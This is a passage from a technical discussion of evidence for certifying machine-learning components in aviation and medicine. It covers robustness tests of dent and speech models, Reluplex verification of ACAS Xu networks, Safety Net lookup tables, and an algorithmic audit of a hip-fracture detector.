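The damage detector is a version of YOLOv5, the same family of networks that SMIRK uses. The team measured its average precision, which combines, over all confidence thresholds, the share of reported dents that are real and the share of real dents that are found. On 522 unaltered test images, the detector scored 55% for dents visible in ordinary light and 69% for dents visible only under an LED lamp. Both scores were far below the 95% target before the robustness tests began.

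For those tests, the team altered the 522 images at levels from 0 (no change) to 9.

| Change | Setting from level 1 to level 9 | Dents in ordinary light | Dents under a lamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian blur | Spread of 0.1 to 0.9 | Failed at most levels | Fell sharply, then levelled off near 30% |
| Vertical or horizontal motion blur | 10 to 90 pixels | Failed | Failed slightly later |
| Random noise | Spread of 0.1 to 0.9 | Failed | Held out slightly longer |
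| Brightness | 1.25 to 3.25 | Failed | Failed |

The team concluded that the detector was less robust for dents in ordinary light, and recommended adding more training images or artificial variations of the existing ones. The comparison between the two kinds of dent is useful because both went through the same changes. It is harder to say whether the detector is robust enough for real inspections, because the team set the levels by formula rather than from measured inspection conditions.

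Motion blur shows how to derive a level from the ODD. The length of the blur in pixels is

b = v · t / s

where v is the speed of the camera relative to the aircraft, t the exposure time and s the width of surface that one pixel covers. Suppose the camera moves at 0.5 metres per second, the exposure lasts a hundredth of a second and each pixel covers 1 millimetre. The blur is then 5 pixels long, half the team's lowest level, so the tests would not show whether the detector works in these conditions. In a dim hangar with an exposure of a tenth of a second, it would be 50 pixels, which is level 5. Boxes around dents are typically 40 to 50 pixels wide, so this blur smears each point across an entire dent. An applicant could respond by requiring better lighting, a slower camera or a shorter exposure.

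The team also tried to prove that the detector was stable, using 48 images in which it had drawn 105 boxes, 61 of them with the right label. All 105 boxes, including the 44 with the wrong label, stayed the same when each pixel in and around a box could change by about one step. For larger changes, the calculated ranges were too wide to be useful.

These proofs do not apply to the detector in the noise tests. To reduce the computation needed for verification, the team had replaced one of the network's mathematical functions and retrained the network. The resulting model performed very differently. On a smaller test set, average precision rose from 52% to 80% for dents in ordinary light and fell from 67% to 15% for dents under a lamp.

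A newer network, YOLOv8, raised average precision on dents to as much as 89%. On lightning strikes, 99% of one version's detections were correct, which the team counted as meeting the target. But the team acknowledged that this version found only 5 of the 13 marks in the test images. The share of marks found matters more if the aim is to find nearly all the damage, and 13 marks are too few for a reliable estimate.

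### Speech recognition and real changes

For speech, the team used the word error rate:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

S is the number of words replaced, D the number left out, I the number wrongly added and N the number of words in the sentence. The team compared Airbus's model, trained on recordings from French airports, with larger networks called transformers, which were trained on public recordings.

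To test robustness, the team sped up 3,595 recordings in steps, each shortening them by a further 5% of their original length. Both the Airbus model and a transformer did relatively well up to the fifth step, where speech is a third faster than normal. Beyond that, the Airbus model got worse faster than the transformer.

The team also compared the models on recordings from Airbus and from ATCO2, a public collection that covers other airports and accents. The last column shows a robustness score that Ben Braiek and Khomh describe, which is accuracy on changed data divided by accuracy on the original data. Accuracy here is one minus the word error rate.

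| Model | Word errors, Airbus recordings | Word errors, ATCO2 recordings | Robustness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airbus model | 11.4% | 91.1% | 0.10 |
| Transformer as published | 34.6% | 36.3% | 0.97 |
| Same transformer, trained further on Airbus data | 14.8% | 29.9% | 0.82 |

The Airbus model almost met its 10% target on familiar recordings but was unusable on the others. The speed test did not reveal this failure. The table also shows why a robustness score is not enough on its own. The published transformer has the best score, but further training reduced its errors on both sets of recordings.

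The team attributed the Airbus model's failure to unfamiliar accents, different recording equipment and airport and airline names absent from its training data. It then tested the model on simulated air traffic recordings, where the error rate was 91% for speakers with German accents, 88% for Swiss German and 90% for Swiss French. The model was trained on French-accented English, so if accent were the main cause, one might expect it to do better with the Swiss French speakers. The similar results suggest that something else about the recordings mattered at least as much.

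When the team sped up these recordings too, the error rate for Swiss French speakers reached 100% at the first level, and the team called the model highly sensitive for this accent. But the model already got nine words in ten wrong before the speed-up, so its error rate had little room to rise.

This is a comparison of a few models on one task, but larger studies of image classifiers point the same way. Taori and colleagues compared 204 of them in 2020 and found that robustness to artificial changes often carried over little or not at all to natural ones, such as newly collected photographs. Training on larger and more varied data was the main exception. Ben Braiek and Khomh describe the measure they used, called effective robustness:

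ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here acc₁ is the model's accuracy on the original test data, acc₂ is its accuracy on the changed data, and β(acc₁) is the accuracy on the changed data expected of other models with the same acc₁. Subtracting β(acc₁) from acc₂ separates robustness from general quality, since a better model usually does better on both sets.

Artificial changes still help testers measure how much blur or noise a model can tolerate, because testers can vary one thing at a time. Failure at a realistic level is a real weakness, but a model that passes may still fail with a new microphone or at a new airport, and only recordings made in those conditions can show whether it does. The MLEAP team reached a similar view on accents, which it could not generate from existing recordings.

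### Estimating generalisation in practice

EASA had hoped that MLEAP would help make generalisation bounds usable. The team calculated four bounds for each of its three aviation applications, before and after training. The table gives the smallest of the four.

| Model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Damage detector (dents) | 2,250 | 15 |
| Speech recogniser | 810 | 7 |
| Collision avoidance | 0.02 | 0.008 |

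If errors range from 0 to 1, an upper bound above 1 rules nothing out. The damage detector's training error has no fixed maximum, which makes its figure even harder to interpret. The team concluded that bounds can be informative for small networks with plenty of data, but not currently for large ones. It estimated that a useful bound for the large models would require more than a billion training examples, whereas the dent detector had 3,659 training images.

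This also undermines LM-14, under which the applicant checks the promised limit against the test data. A limit of 7 will always hold, so the check always passes. Even a tight bound would not have helped Airbus anticipate the problem with the ATCO2 recordings, because bounds assume that new data come from the same distribution as the training data.

The team recommends adding other evidence, such as statistical tests, simulations of different conditions, and conformal prediction, which gives a range of answers meant to contain the right one with a chosen probability. It also wants developers to examine the remaining errors with experts.

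### Recommended methods and their limits

For LM-11, the team recommends retraining the model on different parts of the training data and comparing the results. With the crater classifier, this revealed a gap in the data. The classifier's accuracy dropped sharply when the team removed about 10% of the training images and recovered when they removed 12%. Most of the images whose removal caused the drop showed craters from directly above, while those whose removal caused the recovery showed them at an angle. The network had apparently learned two kinds of crater, and its accuracy depended on the balance between them.

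Retraining a large model often takes too much computing time. On the project's server, training the large speech transformer once would have taken an estimated 2,000 days. A smaller version took 10 hours but got nearly every word wrong. The team warns that a certification auditor might need access to the applicant's computers, or to equally powerful ones, to repeat such tests.

The team recommends formal proofs for LM-12 and statistical tests of edge and corner cases for LM-13, with experts designing especially dangerous scenarios. Belkacem and colleagues consider field trials and expert judgement on their own suitable only for less critical uses, because these methods give less confidence in the result.

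Most proof tools are still academic prototypes. Checking a single image with a detector for cars and pedestrians took 15 to 75 minutes, even when noise affected no more than 15% of the picture. The team also tried to measure how much noise would change a speech recogniser's transcript of one recording, but reached the limits of its hardware first. For models that process text, researchers had not yet properly defined local robustness, partly because it is unclear what counts as a small change to a sentence.

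The team's ratings of these tools call for some caution. It gave the highest overall marks to Saimple, which Numalis sells, and based the ratings partly on its general knowledge of the tools. Numalis also edits the ISO/IEC 24029 series, so its expertise is relevant, but an applicant should compare the tools independently before choosing one. The limits on size matter much less for the collision avoidance model, whose networks have only about 13,000 weights each and take five numbers as input.

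## Collision avoidance networks: checking every input

The collision avoidance networks in the MLEAP project are prototypes for ACAS X, the planned successor to the system that warns airline pilots of other aircraft. They approximate a table that gives the correct advice for every situation on a grid, so engineers can check a network at every grid point instead of estimating its error rate from a sample.

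### From a table to small networks

The designers of ACAS X modelled encounters as a Markov decision process, which describes how a situation may develop after each possible action. A program uses this model to score every advisory in every situation. The scores are meant to prevent collisions without needless alarms. In flight, the system issues the advisory with the best score. ACAS Xa issues pilots advisories to climb or descend, and ACAS Xu, the version for uncrewed aircraft, adds left and right turns.

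The scores are stored in a table, and *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani et al., 2026) puts the original at hundreds of gigabytes. A version of the ACAS Xu table with about 1/180 as many entries still exceeds 2 GB and would need at least 4 GiB of memory on board, while a recent flight management computer has 512 MB.

Neural networks can store nearly the same advice in far less space. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes 45 networks that together take up less than 3 MB. Each network takes five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's bearing and heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. Each covers one combination of the previous advisory and the time left until the aircraft lose their vertical separation. It scores five advisories: "clear of conflict", a weak turn left or right (1.5° per second) and a strong turn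 left or right (3° per second).

Machine learning developers rarely have a complete table of correct answers. Vidot, Gabreau and colleagues (2021), in *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning*, point out that nobody can write down every way a runway may look in different weather and light. Instead, developers collect millions of images and hope these fill the gaps in the requirements.

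The networks need checking even when there is a table, because they reproduce it imperfectly. Earlier certification work on collision avoidance included 1.5 million simulated encounters. If these were all independent and none ended in failure, the 3/n rule would put the failure rate below two per million encounters. Katz and colleagues considered such testing insufficient because it can't rule out faulty behaviour between the tested points.

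### How Reluplex proves a property

The program Reluplex searches for an input that violates a stated property. If it finds one, engineers have a failure case. If it shows that none exists, the property holds for every input in the region, including those between grid points.

The difficulty comes from the units that make up the network. Each adds up its weighted inputs and applies the function

ReLU(x) = max(0, x)

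so it passes on a positive total unchanged (the unit is active) and turns a negative one into zero (it is inactive). If engineers knew which units were active, the rest of the network would be simple linear arithmetic. The simplex method, a standard algorithm from the 1940s, could then determine whether any input violates the property. But which units are active depends on the input, so a solver may have to split the problem into cases.

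Take a network with two units that computes

y = max(0, x) + max(0, −x)

for x between −1 and 1, with the property that y never exceeds 1. If x is positive, only the first unit is active and y = x. If x is negative, only the second is active and y = −x. If x is zero, so is y. The property holds in every case, so the solver has proved it without trying individual values of x.

A network with n units can have 2ⁿ cases, so an ACAS Xu network, with 300 units, can have about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Reluplex avoids most of them by leaving the states of the units open at first. It looks for a solution that allows some units' inputs and outputs not to match, then tries to repair the mismatches. It splits the problem into an active and an inactive case only after it has had to repair the same unit five times. It also calculates the range of each unit's total. If the total is positive throughout the region, the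 unit must be active and needs no split. Katz and colleagues often found that splitting on about 10% of the units settled all the others.

### What Reluplex found

Katz and colleagues tested ten properties. The table shows seven of them, with the total computing time for the networks on which Reluplex reached an answer.

| Property | Networks | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Intruder distant and much slower: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a limit | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer for 4 | 110 hours |
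| 2. Similar situation: "clear of conflict" is never the worst advisory | 36 | Proved for 1, violated by 35 | 23 hours |
| 3 and 4. Intruder directly ahead: never "clear of conflict" | 42 each | Proved for all | 11 hours |
| 5. Intruder near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5 hours |
| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | No answer | – |
| 8. Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | Violated | 11 hours |

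They also proved the three remaining properties, each for a single network.

The networks violated property 2 because the written property was too strict. They are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory, so they may continue a turn even when the intruder is far away, and the team later decided that this behaviour was acceptable. The violation of property 8 was an error in the network. Reluplex found an input on which the network's output did not match the table. Signs of this error had already appeared in simulations, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

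The method was hard to extend because of its computing time. Property 1 took an average of 2.7 hours for each network solved, and each additional unit can double the number of cases. Katz and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete, so they expected poor performance in the worst case. Computing time also depends on the size of the region. For one input, proving local robustness took 6 seconds for changes of up to 0.01 and 4 hours for changes of up to 0.1.

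The proofs have other limits. Reluplex uses rounded arithmetic for speed, and its safeguards against rounding errors do not guarantee a correct result. Katz and colleagues also left open whether following the networks' advice prevents collisions.

### What verification tools can handle now

Tools have improved a great deal since 2017. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report the results of an annual contest in which tools solve the same tasks on rented computers of equal cost. One set of 186 tasks covers the ten ACAS Xu properties, with the first four applied to all 45 networks. Three tools, α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and Vibecheck, solved every task within the limit of 116 seconds each. They proved that the property held in 139 tasks and found counterexamples in the other 47. PyRAT needed less than three seconds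 for each of the first 45 tasks, all of them proofs. Part of the gain comes from better hardware, since all three ran on machines with graphics processors.

Results on image networks are more mixed. The table gives the best tool's result on five sets of tasks.

| Network | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Image classifier with 138 million parameters (VGG16) | 18 of 18 |
| Simplified object detector for images of 52 by 52 pixels | 66 of 72 |
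| Small vision transformers | 200 of 200 |
| Image classifiers trained to be provably robust, mostly hard tasks | 38 of 60 |
| Traffic sign classifiers | 36 of 45, all counterexamples |

The first row shows that a proof can be possible even for a network with many parameters. But these tasks involve checking whether a classification stays the same under certain changes to one picture, sometimes to a single pixel, while the ACAS Xu properties cover whole regions of possible encounters.

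The tools also make mistakes. In the main part of the contest, eight of the thirteen gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The winner, α,β-CROWN, had one such answer, NeuralSAT had 94, and an unfinished tool called Agate had 955. The organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance, so they can reject a false proof only if another tool produces a valid counterexample.

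This casts some doubt on the transformer result. ACT, the only tool to solve all 200 tasks, gave ten wrong answers elsewhere, and the next best tool solved only 123. The designers of those tasks had removed most cases with known counterexamples, so a false proof could easily go unnoticed. An applicant who relies on a proof should confirm it with a second, independent tool. The organisers want tools to eventually produce proofs that another program can check.

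### Storing the failures

Proving selected properties still leaves most of the table's advice unchecked. In 2021, Damour and colleagues proposed a design called a Safety Net, which checks all of it and keeps a list of the network's errors. The 2026 version by Christensen and colleagues works as follows:

1. Engineers train a network on the whole table.
2. They run the trained network at every grid point and compare its advisory with the table's.
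3. Wherever the two differ, they store the input and the table's answer in a small lookup table.
4. In flight, the software looks in the small table first. If the current situation is there, it issues the stored answer. Otherwise, it runs the network.

The list of failure cases is therefore part of the product. Retraining a network to fix one error can introduce others, but adding an entry to the small table changes the output for only one input.

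Christensen and colleagues use the same data for training, validation and testing. This is acceptable here because the network has to reproduce a known, finite list, with no unseen grid points to generalise to, but it would normally be a serious mistake. They also train each network five times and keep the best run. The measured error is still exact because it is counted over all points, whereas choosing the best run on a sample would make the measured error too low. Engineers can also repair a network and run the full check again without the test set losing its value.

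### Boxes in 2021, points in 2026

Damour and colleagues divided the situations into boxes bounded by neighbouring grid values. For each box, they tried to prove that the network's advisories were consistent with the table throughout. They first used a fast tool called DeepPoly, then ran two solvers, Reluplex and Planet, on the boxes DeepPoly could not decide. They stored any box without a proof in the small table. Some of these boxes may have been harmless, but storing them only uses more memory.

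This gives a guarantee for continuous regions, but the proofs are demanding. According to Christensen and colleagues, the 2021 study covered only turning advice, with one value for the time remaining and one fixed speed for each aircraft. Even so, it required 304,000 boxes. The best networks agreed with the table in about 95% to 96% of cases and took up 122 to 218 MB, while the stored corrections needed less than 0.2 MB. Damour and colleagues did not publish the details needed to reproduce the results.

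The 2026 version replaces the proofs with a simple comparison at each grid point. This is fast enough to cover both turning and climbing advice and every value of the time remaining, but it no longer provides a guarantee between grid points. Christensen and colleagues have published their networks, tables and code.

### The 2026 results

Christensen and colleagues used HCAS and VCAS, simplified public versions of the horizontal and vertical systems. HCAS has 40 networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and eight values of the time remaining. The inputs to each network cover 32 distances, 41 bearings and 41 headings, which makes 53,792 combinations. VCAS has nine networks, one for each previous advisory. The inputs to each cover 65 height differences, 39 vertical speeds for each of the two aircraft and 41 values of the time remaining, which makes 4,053,465 combinations.

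Multiplying the number of points by the share on which network and table disagree gives the number of stored failures:

HCAS: 40 × 53,792 × 0.35% ≈ 7,500

VCAS: 9 × 4,053,465 × 2.23% ≈ 810,000

| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Points checked | 2.15 million | 36.5 million |
| Agreement with the table | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the stored failures | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
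| Total size | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

Both would fit into the 512 MB of a current flight computer. On a workstation's ordinary processor, HCAS takes about 20 microseconds to produce an answer and VCAS about 46, while ACAS X needs only one answer a second. At that speed, rechecking all the VCAS points after a change would take about half an hour.

The stored failures make up more than 99% of the VCAS total, largely because the search structure uses about 280 bytes for each one. Christensen and colleagues calculate that 17 bytes would be enough and estimate that a compact format would reduce the total to around 20 MiB.

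They compare their totals with the 4 GiB that a table-based ACAS X would need, which makes HCAS about 860 times smaller and VCAS about 18 times smaller. The comparison is too generous, because HCAS and VCAS cover far fewer situations than the full system. Their software also issues only the best advisory at the nearest grid point, so a plain list with one byte per point would give the same output. That list would take 2.05 MiB for HCAS and 34.8 MiB for VCAS, each much less than the corresponding Safety Net, so the networks save no memory in the published systems. Even the planned compact format for VCAS would be no smaller than a list with half a byte per point, which is enough for nine advisories.

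### Would it work at full scale?

HCAS fixes the speed of both aircraft at 200 feet per second (about 220 km/h), but the standard for ACAS Xu covers speeds up to 600 knots (about 1,100 km/h). VCAS leaves out the fastest climbs and descents. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a full grid would have about 1.2 billion points for each horizontal network and 130 million for each vertical one. They expect a production system to be considerably larger and present their work as a demonstration of the method.

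A rough calculation suggests that networks would be more useful at that scale. With 40 horizontal networks, a plain list of advisories would need 48 GB. If the networks still matched the table at 99.65% of points, a Safety Net would have to store 168 million failures. At 21 bytes each (five coordinates and an advisory), these would take up about 3.5 GB, which is 93% less than the plain list but still seven times the memory of the flight computer. For the failures to fit, the networks would have to match the table at about 99.95% of points, on a much more complicated task.

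### Between the grid points

Real aircraft are rarely exactly on a grid point, so the 2026 software rounds each situation to the nearest one before consulting the small table or the network. The network therefore receives only inputs that have been checked. But rounding can change the advice. Bearings in HCAS are 9° apart, so the software may treat an intruder 40,000 feet (about 12 km) away as if it were almost 1 km to one side of its true position.

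In these gaps, the original table-based systems instead interpolate the scores between neighbouring grid points. Suppose a turn scores 9 points higher than "clear of conflict" at 5,000 feet and 1 point lower at 7,000 feet, the next distance on the grid. With interpolation, the two scores are equal at 6,800 feet, so the system advises a turn at any shorter distance in this range. With rounding, the advice changes at 6,000 feet. The Safety Net matches the table at every grid point, but between 6,000 and 6,800 feet it would report "clear of conflict" where the original system would advise a turn.

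Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee applies only to the grid. They describe the rounding as a deliberate departure from the original systems and leave continuous coverage to future work. The 2021 method is one way to achieve it, and current tools should be able to handle many more boxes than the tools available at the time. Until someone does this, a safety assessment would need separate evidence that the rounding is harmless, such as a comparison with interpolation in simulated encounters.

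### Is the table right?

The Safety Net reproduces the table's mistakes along with its correct answers. If the Markov model underestimates how sharply intruders turn, some of the advice will be wrong, and the check will still find perfect agreement. Christensen and colleagues treat the table as the formal specification, so they require only that the network match it. This division of work is reasonable, provided that somebody else shows that the table is safe.

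Earlier researchers proved some collision avoidance properties for the original HCAS and VCAS networks, accounting for how the aircraft move after each advisory. Those proofs do not automatically apply to the Safety Nets, which use newly trained networks and round their inputs.

### How far this meets EASA's objectives

Christensen and colleagues list eleven EASA objectives that the design fulfils or partly addresses, seven for the trained model and four for the inference model. EASA has not endorsed their assessment.

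The case for checking every input is strongest for measuring performance (LM-09) and testing against requirements (LM-10). If the requirement is that the network match the table at every grid point, the check tests it completely and gives the safety assessment an exact count of mismatches instead of an estimate.

Christensen and colleagues claim that the generalisation gap (LM-04 and LM-14) is exactly zero, but this is true only of the combined system on the grid. EASA's Proposed Issue 03 splits LM-04 into a bound given before training and one checked afterwards. Christensen and colleagues say the design meets the second, but concede that large networks still cannot meet the first.

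Stability (LM-12) is the weakest part of the argument. Christensen and colleagues regard it as a by-product of checking every point, but a correct answer at each point does not show how the advice changes between neighbouring points. Near the midpoint between two points, a little sensor noise can switch the advice from a left turn to a right turn. Engineers could look for such places with a separate test that compares neighbouring entries in the table, which would be easy with a complete list.

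The small number of inputs helps with robustness (LM-13) because the software can detect a distance or speed outside the permitted range with a simple comparison. No such comparison can detect an unfamiliar image. The range check would still miss a faulty sensor that reports a plausible but wrong distance.

The objectives for the inference model also depend on where engineers run the check. Christensen and colleagues measured speed on a workstation, but a flight computer may round numbers slightly differently, which could change the advisory where two scores are almost equal. Engineers would have to repeat the check on the target device or show that the device produces identical results. If analysts gave the function assurance level A or B, EASA's initial restriction would exclude it anyway.

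The approach requires a complete set of reference answers. Christensen and colleagues limit their claim of a zero gap to inputs that engineers can meaningfully divide into a grid. The number of grid points grows quickly with the number of inputs. With 40 values for each, five inputs give about 100 million points, which the workstation could check in 80 minutes at the speed measured for VCAS. Ten inputs give about 10^16 points, which would take some 15,000 years. Developers of runway and pedestrian detectors still have to rely on samples because these systems take whole images as input.

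## A hip fracture detector: collecting and ranking failure cases

Like other image models, a model that reads X-rays has to be tested on samples. *Validation and algorithmic audit of a deep learning system* (Oakden-Rayner, Gale and colleagues, 2022) tested a neural network that finds hip fractures, then examined its mistakes one by one. The network did better than radiologists on average, but it often failed on patients with abnormal bones. The score threshold it used for reporting fractures also did not suit a second hospital.

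The team used pelvic X-rays taken at the Royal Adelaide Hospital in Australia from 2005 to 2015, and split each image into left and right hips. They excluded the 18,981 of 69,344 hips that contained metal implants, so more than a quarter of the hips fall outside the model's ODD. They used 45,786 of the remaining hips for development and the other 4,577, from different patients in the emergency department, for testing. The test set included 640 fractures. The team confirmed the diagnoses with radiology reports, later scans and surgical records. Surgeons had operated on 91% of the fractures, so the labels did not depend only on someone's reading of the X-ray.

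### Comparison with radiologists

The model gives each hip a score between 0 and 1 and reports a fracture if the score is above a threshold. Sensitivity is the share of fractures it finds, and specificity is the share of unbroken hips it does not report as fractured. Both depend on the threshold, unlike the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen fractured hip gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unbroken one.

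Five radiologists read 400 of the test images, half of them fractures, on high-quality monitors. The model missed nine fractures and raised one false alarm, for a sensitivity of 95.5% and a specificity of 99.5%. The highest sensitivity among the radiologists was 94.5%, and the highest specificity was 97.5%. The model's AUC was 0.994, compared with 0.969 for the radiologists as a group.

The size of this lead depends on how the team counted uncertain answers. Radiologists could answer "likely fracture, needs further imaging", but the main analysis counted only definite fractures as detections because the model is supposed to save patients from waiting for another scan. When the team counted the "likely fracture" answers too, the radiologists' AUC rose to 0.985, with a 95% range of 0.958 to 1.000 that includes the model's score. The radiologists also saw only the X-ray, whereas in practice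 they would have other information about the patient.

### A threshold that did not carry over

The team then tested the unchanged model on 81 hips from Stanford University Medical Center in California.

| Test images | Threshold | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adelaide, 400 hips read by radiologists | 0.62 | 0.994 | 95.5% | 99.5% |
| Adelaide, all 4,577 test hips | 0.62 | 0.994 | 94.5% | 99.1% |
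| Stanford, 81 hips | 0.62 | 0.980 | 75.0% | 100% |
| Stanford, 81 hips | 0.0001 | 0.980 | 97.4% | 87.8% |

At the original threshold, the model missed 10 of Stanford's 40 fractures. The sample is small, but even the upper end of the 95% range for sensitivity, about 87%, is well below the Adelaide result. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues conclude that the model would be clinically unusable there without a new threshold.

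Oakden-Rayner's doctoral thesis, *Closing the implementation gap in pre-deployment medical AI study design* (2021), includes an earlier version of the study. According to the thesis, the team chose 0.62 on the development data to match the highest sensitivity of any radiologist. Oakden-Rayner does not explain the shift and suggests that a model with a stable AUC should also have a fairly stable sensitivity.

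The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can stay the same even when every score falls. Suppose fractures at one hospital score between 0.7 and 0.9, and unbroken hips score below 0.4. If a different X-ray machine halved every score, the AUC would not change, but no fracture would reach the threshold of 0.62. The cause of the lower scores at Stanford is still unclear.

A safety assessment therefore needs the sensitivity measured on the hospital's own images, at the threshold it will use. The team found the threshold of 0.0001 by looking at the Stanford results, so the 97.4% is probably too high. To measure a sensitivity near 95% to within three percentage points, a hospital would need about 200 fractures. If 14% of its hip X-rays showed a fracture, as in the Adelaide test set, it would have to label about 1,450 images.

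### The medical algorithmic audit

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues followed a method that Liu, Glocker and colleagues (2022), in *The medical algorithmic audit*, published alongside the study. They adapted it from a general framework for auditing AI inside companies. It separates single errors from failure modes, which are errors that recur under certain conditions. A correct answer reached for a bad reason also counts as an error, because it makes later mistakes likely. The main steps are:

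1. **Map the clinical pathway.** Auditors state what the model is for, what happens before and after it runs, and who might notice a mistake. In Adelaide, a detected fracture would lead to admission under the orthopaedic team and further scans if necessary.
2. **List possible failures.** They work out what could go wrong at each point and rank the risks. They also collect the test data, earlier results and a description of the training data.
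3. **Read the errors one by one.** A specialist looks at every missed case and false alarm for common features, and compares them with cases the model got right.
4. **Group them.** Auditors compare performance across patient groups, such as age bands, and across types of disease. They add any group suggested by the errors.
5. **Test the suspected groups on further cases.** Small groups produce misleading results by chance, so auditors need a larger sample to confirm a pattern.
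6. **Record the result.** The report contains the evidence, the remaining risks and the decision, and sets a date for another audit.

Liu and colleagues also suggest changing inputs to provoke failures. They want developers and hospitals to carry out the audit together, because developers can change the model while hospitals can change how they use it. Hospitals rarely need the model's code, because most of the audit requires only a way to submit new cases and see the outputs.

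### What the error review found

The groups chosen in advance showed no obvious problem. The table gives some of them, with the AUC for the model and the radiologists.

| Group | Cases | Model | Radiologists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients over 80 | 225 | 0.988 | 0.967 |
| Subtle fractures | 9 | 0.964 | 0.982 |
| Moderately displaced fractures | 56 | 1.000 | 0.990 |
| Severely displaced fractures | 74 | 1.000 | 0.946 |
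| All | 400 | 0.994 | 0.969 |

The model did worse than the radiologists only on subtle fractures, of which there were just nine. The team had no data on race or ethnicity, so they could not test how the model performed across racial or ethnic groups.

A radiologist then reviewed all ten errors and noticed that several involved abnormal bones. The team rechecked the 400 images and found six hips with either Paget's disease, which disturbs the structure of bone, or a severely deformed femoral head (the ball of the joint). The model had misclassified three of them, missing two fractures and raising its only false alarm. Its error rate was 50% in this group, compared with 2.5% overall.

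Six cases are very few, but the pattern is unlikely to be a coincidence. If the ten errors had fallen at random among the 400 images, the chance of three or more landing in a particular group of six would be about 1 in 4,600. The radiologist could have noticed other patterns instead, but even with 100 possible groups of this size, the chance of such a result in at least one of them would be about 2%. The true error rate for images of this kind is much less certain and could be anywhere from 12% to 88%.

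Oakden-Rayner and colleagues accept that such findings may not be statistically reliable, but say the purpose is to discover possible problems. They could have found about 60 more cases by labelling the other 4,177 test images, assuming abnormal bones are equally common in those.

The model also missed a badly displaced fracture that doctors would easily see. The AUC for both moderately and severely displaced fractures is 1.000, so the model must have scored this one above nearly every unbroken hip, but still below the 0.62 threshold. AUCs alone could not have revealed the mistake. Heatmaps suggested that the model relied on the inner edge of the bone and often ignored the outer edge, though the team warns against reading much into them.

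The review also depended heavily on the lead author, who helped develop the model, prepared the Adelaide test data, defined the fracture types and examined the errors. AMLAS, which SMIRK's developers followed, would have required independent testers.

### Rating one failure

Liu and colleagues rank risks with failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), a method from engineering. Analysts rate how severe each failure is, how often it occurs and how likely it is to go unnoticed until it does harm. They multiply the ratings to get a risk priority number and deal with the failures with the highest numbers first.

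The hip audit rated severity and occurrence from 1 to 4. A severity of 4 meant possible injury or death. An occurrence of 4 meant several times a day, and 1 meant at most once in six months. The auditors left out detection because most failures would be hard to notice in the existing workflow, so nearly all would have received the same rating.

The row below uses these scales and the published counts, but the ratings are illustrative. Adelaide took about 4,600 usable hip images a year, with about 500 fractures. If 1.5% of the fractures were in abnormal bones and the model missed two-thirds of those, it would miss about five a year.

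| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Failure | The model misses a fracture in an abnormal bone |
| Possible cause | Too few such fractures in the training data |
| Effect | The patient goes home with a broken hip or waits longer for surgery |
| Severity | 4 |
| Occurrence | 2 (about five a year) |
| Risk priority number | 4 × 2 = 8, out of a possible 16 |

The Stanford problem would rank higher. At a hospital with 500 fractures a year, a model with 75% sensitivity would miss 125, or two or three a week. An occurrence of 3 gives this problem a number of 12, so the hospital should not use the model until it has set and tested a local threshold. A false alarm in an abnormal bone might have a severity of 2, because it usually leads to an unnecessary scan. At about 20 false alarms a year, its number would be 4, and monitoring might be enough.

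For the missed fractures in abnormal bones, the hospital has three main options:

- **Restrict use.** Staff could send patients with known bone disease straight to a radiologist. This would affect only about 70 hips a year, but works only if staff recognise the condition before the model runs.
- **Add a human check.** A radiologist could read every image the model clears before the patient leaves. This would catch more kinds of error, but the model clears more than four-fifths of the images, so it would save little work.
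- **Retrain.** The developers could give more weight to abnormal bones in training. At the same rate of 1.5%, the development data would contain only about 70 fractures of this kind, and the new model would need fresh test data.

A rating of 8 justifies the first option, which is cheap, while the team collects more cases. If the team found that the model missed such fractures every week, the occurrence rating would rise to 3 and the case for retraining would be stronger. The actual audit similarly called for further monitoring of false alarms in deformed hips and, if the failure mode was confirmed, possibly excluding such patients. Liu and colleagues warn that exclusions can leave some groups with worse care.

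### Why multiplying the ratings is arbitrary

The ratings are ranks, so a severity of 4 is worse than a severity of 2 but not necessarily twice as bad. *Assessment of the Exposure of Turkey Farmers to Antimicrobial Resistance*, which uses FMEA in a different field, explains that multiplying the ratings treats them as true quantities. The product also looks more precise than the judgements behind it, since multiplying three ratings from 1 to 10 gives a scale that runs to 1,000.

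Changing the numbers assigned to the severity levels can reverse a ranking, even if the levels stay in the same order. Suppose failure A has a severity of 4 and an occurrence of 1, and failure B has a severity of 2 and an occurrence of 3. B ranks higher, by 6 to 4. If the four severity levels were numbered 1, 3, 9 and 27 instead, because death is far worse than inconvenience, A would rank higher, by 27 to 9.

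In an example from *Towards quality management of artificial intelligence systems for medical applications*, a faulty prediction from a non-robust model scores 3 for occurrence, 8 for severity and 10 for detection, giving a product of 240. A doctor's misreading of the data scores 3, 10 and 4, giving 120. The faulty prediction is less severe, and its product is twice as high only because it is harder to notice.

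Liu and colleagues accept part of this criticism. They say the number is not a measure of safety, and they advise against setting a limit for acceptable risk. They also warn that FMEA can be incomplete and hard to reproduce, citing *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012). For that study, two hospital teams analysed the use of two antibiotics, and Shebl and colleagues compared the findings with the hospital's incident reports.

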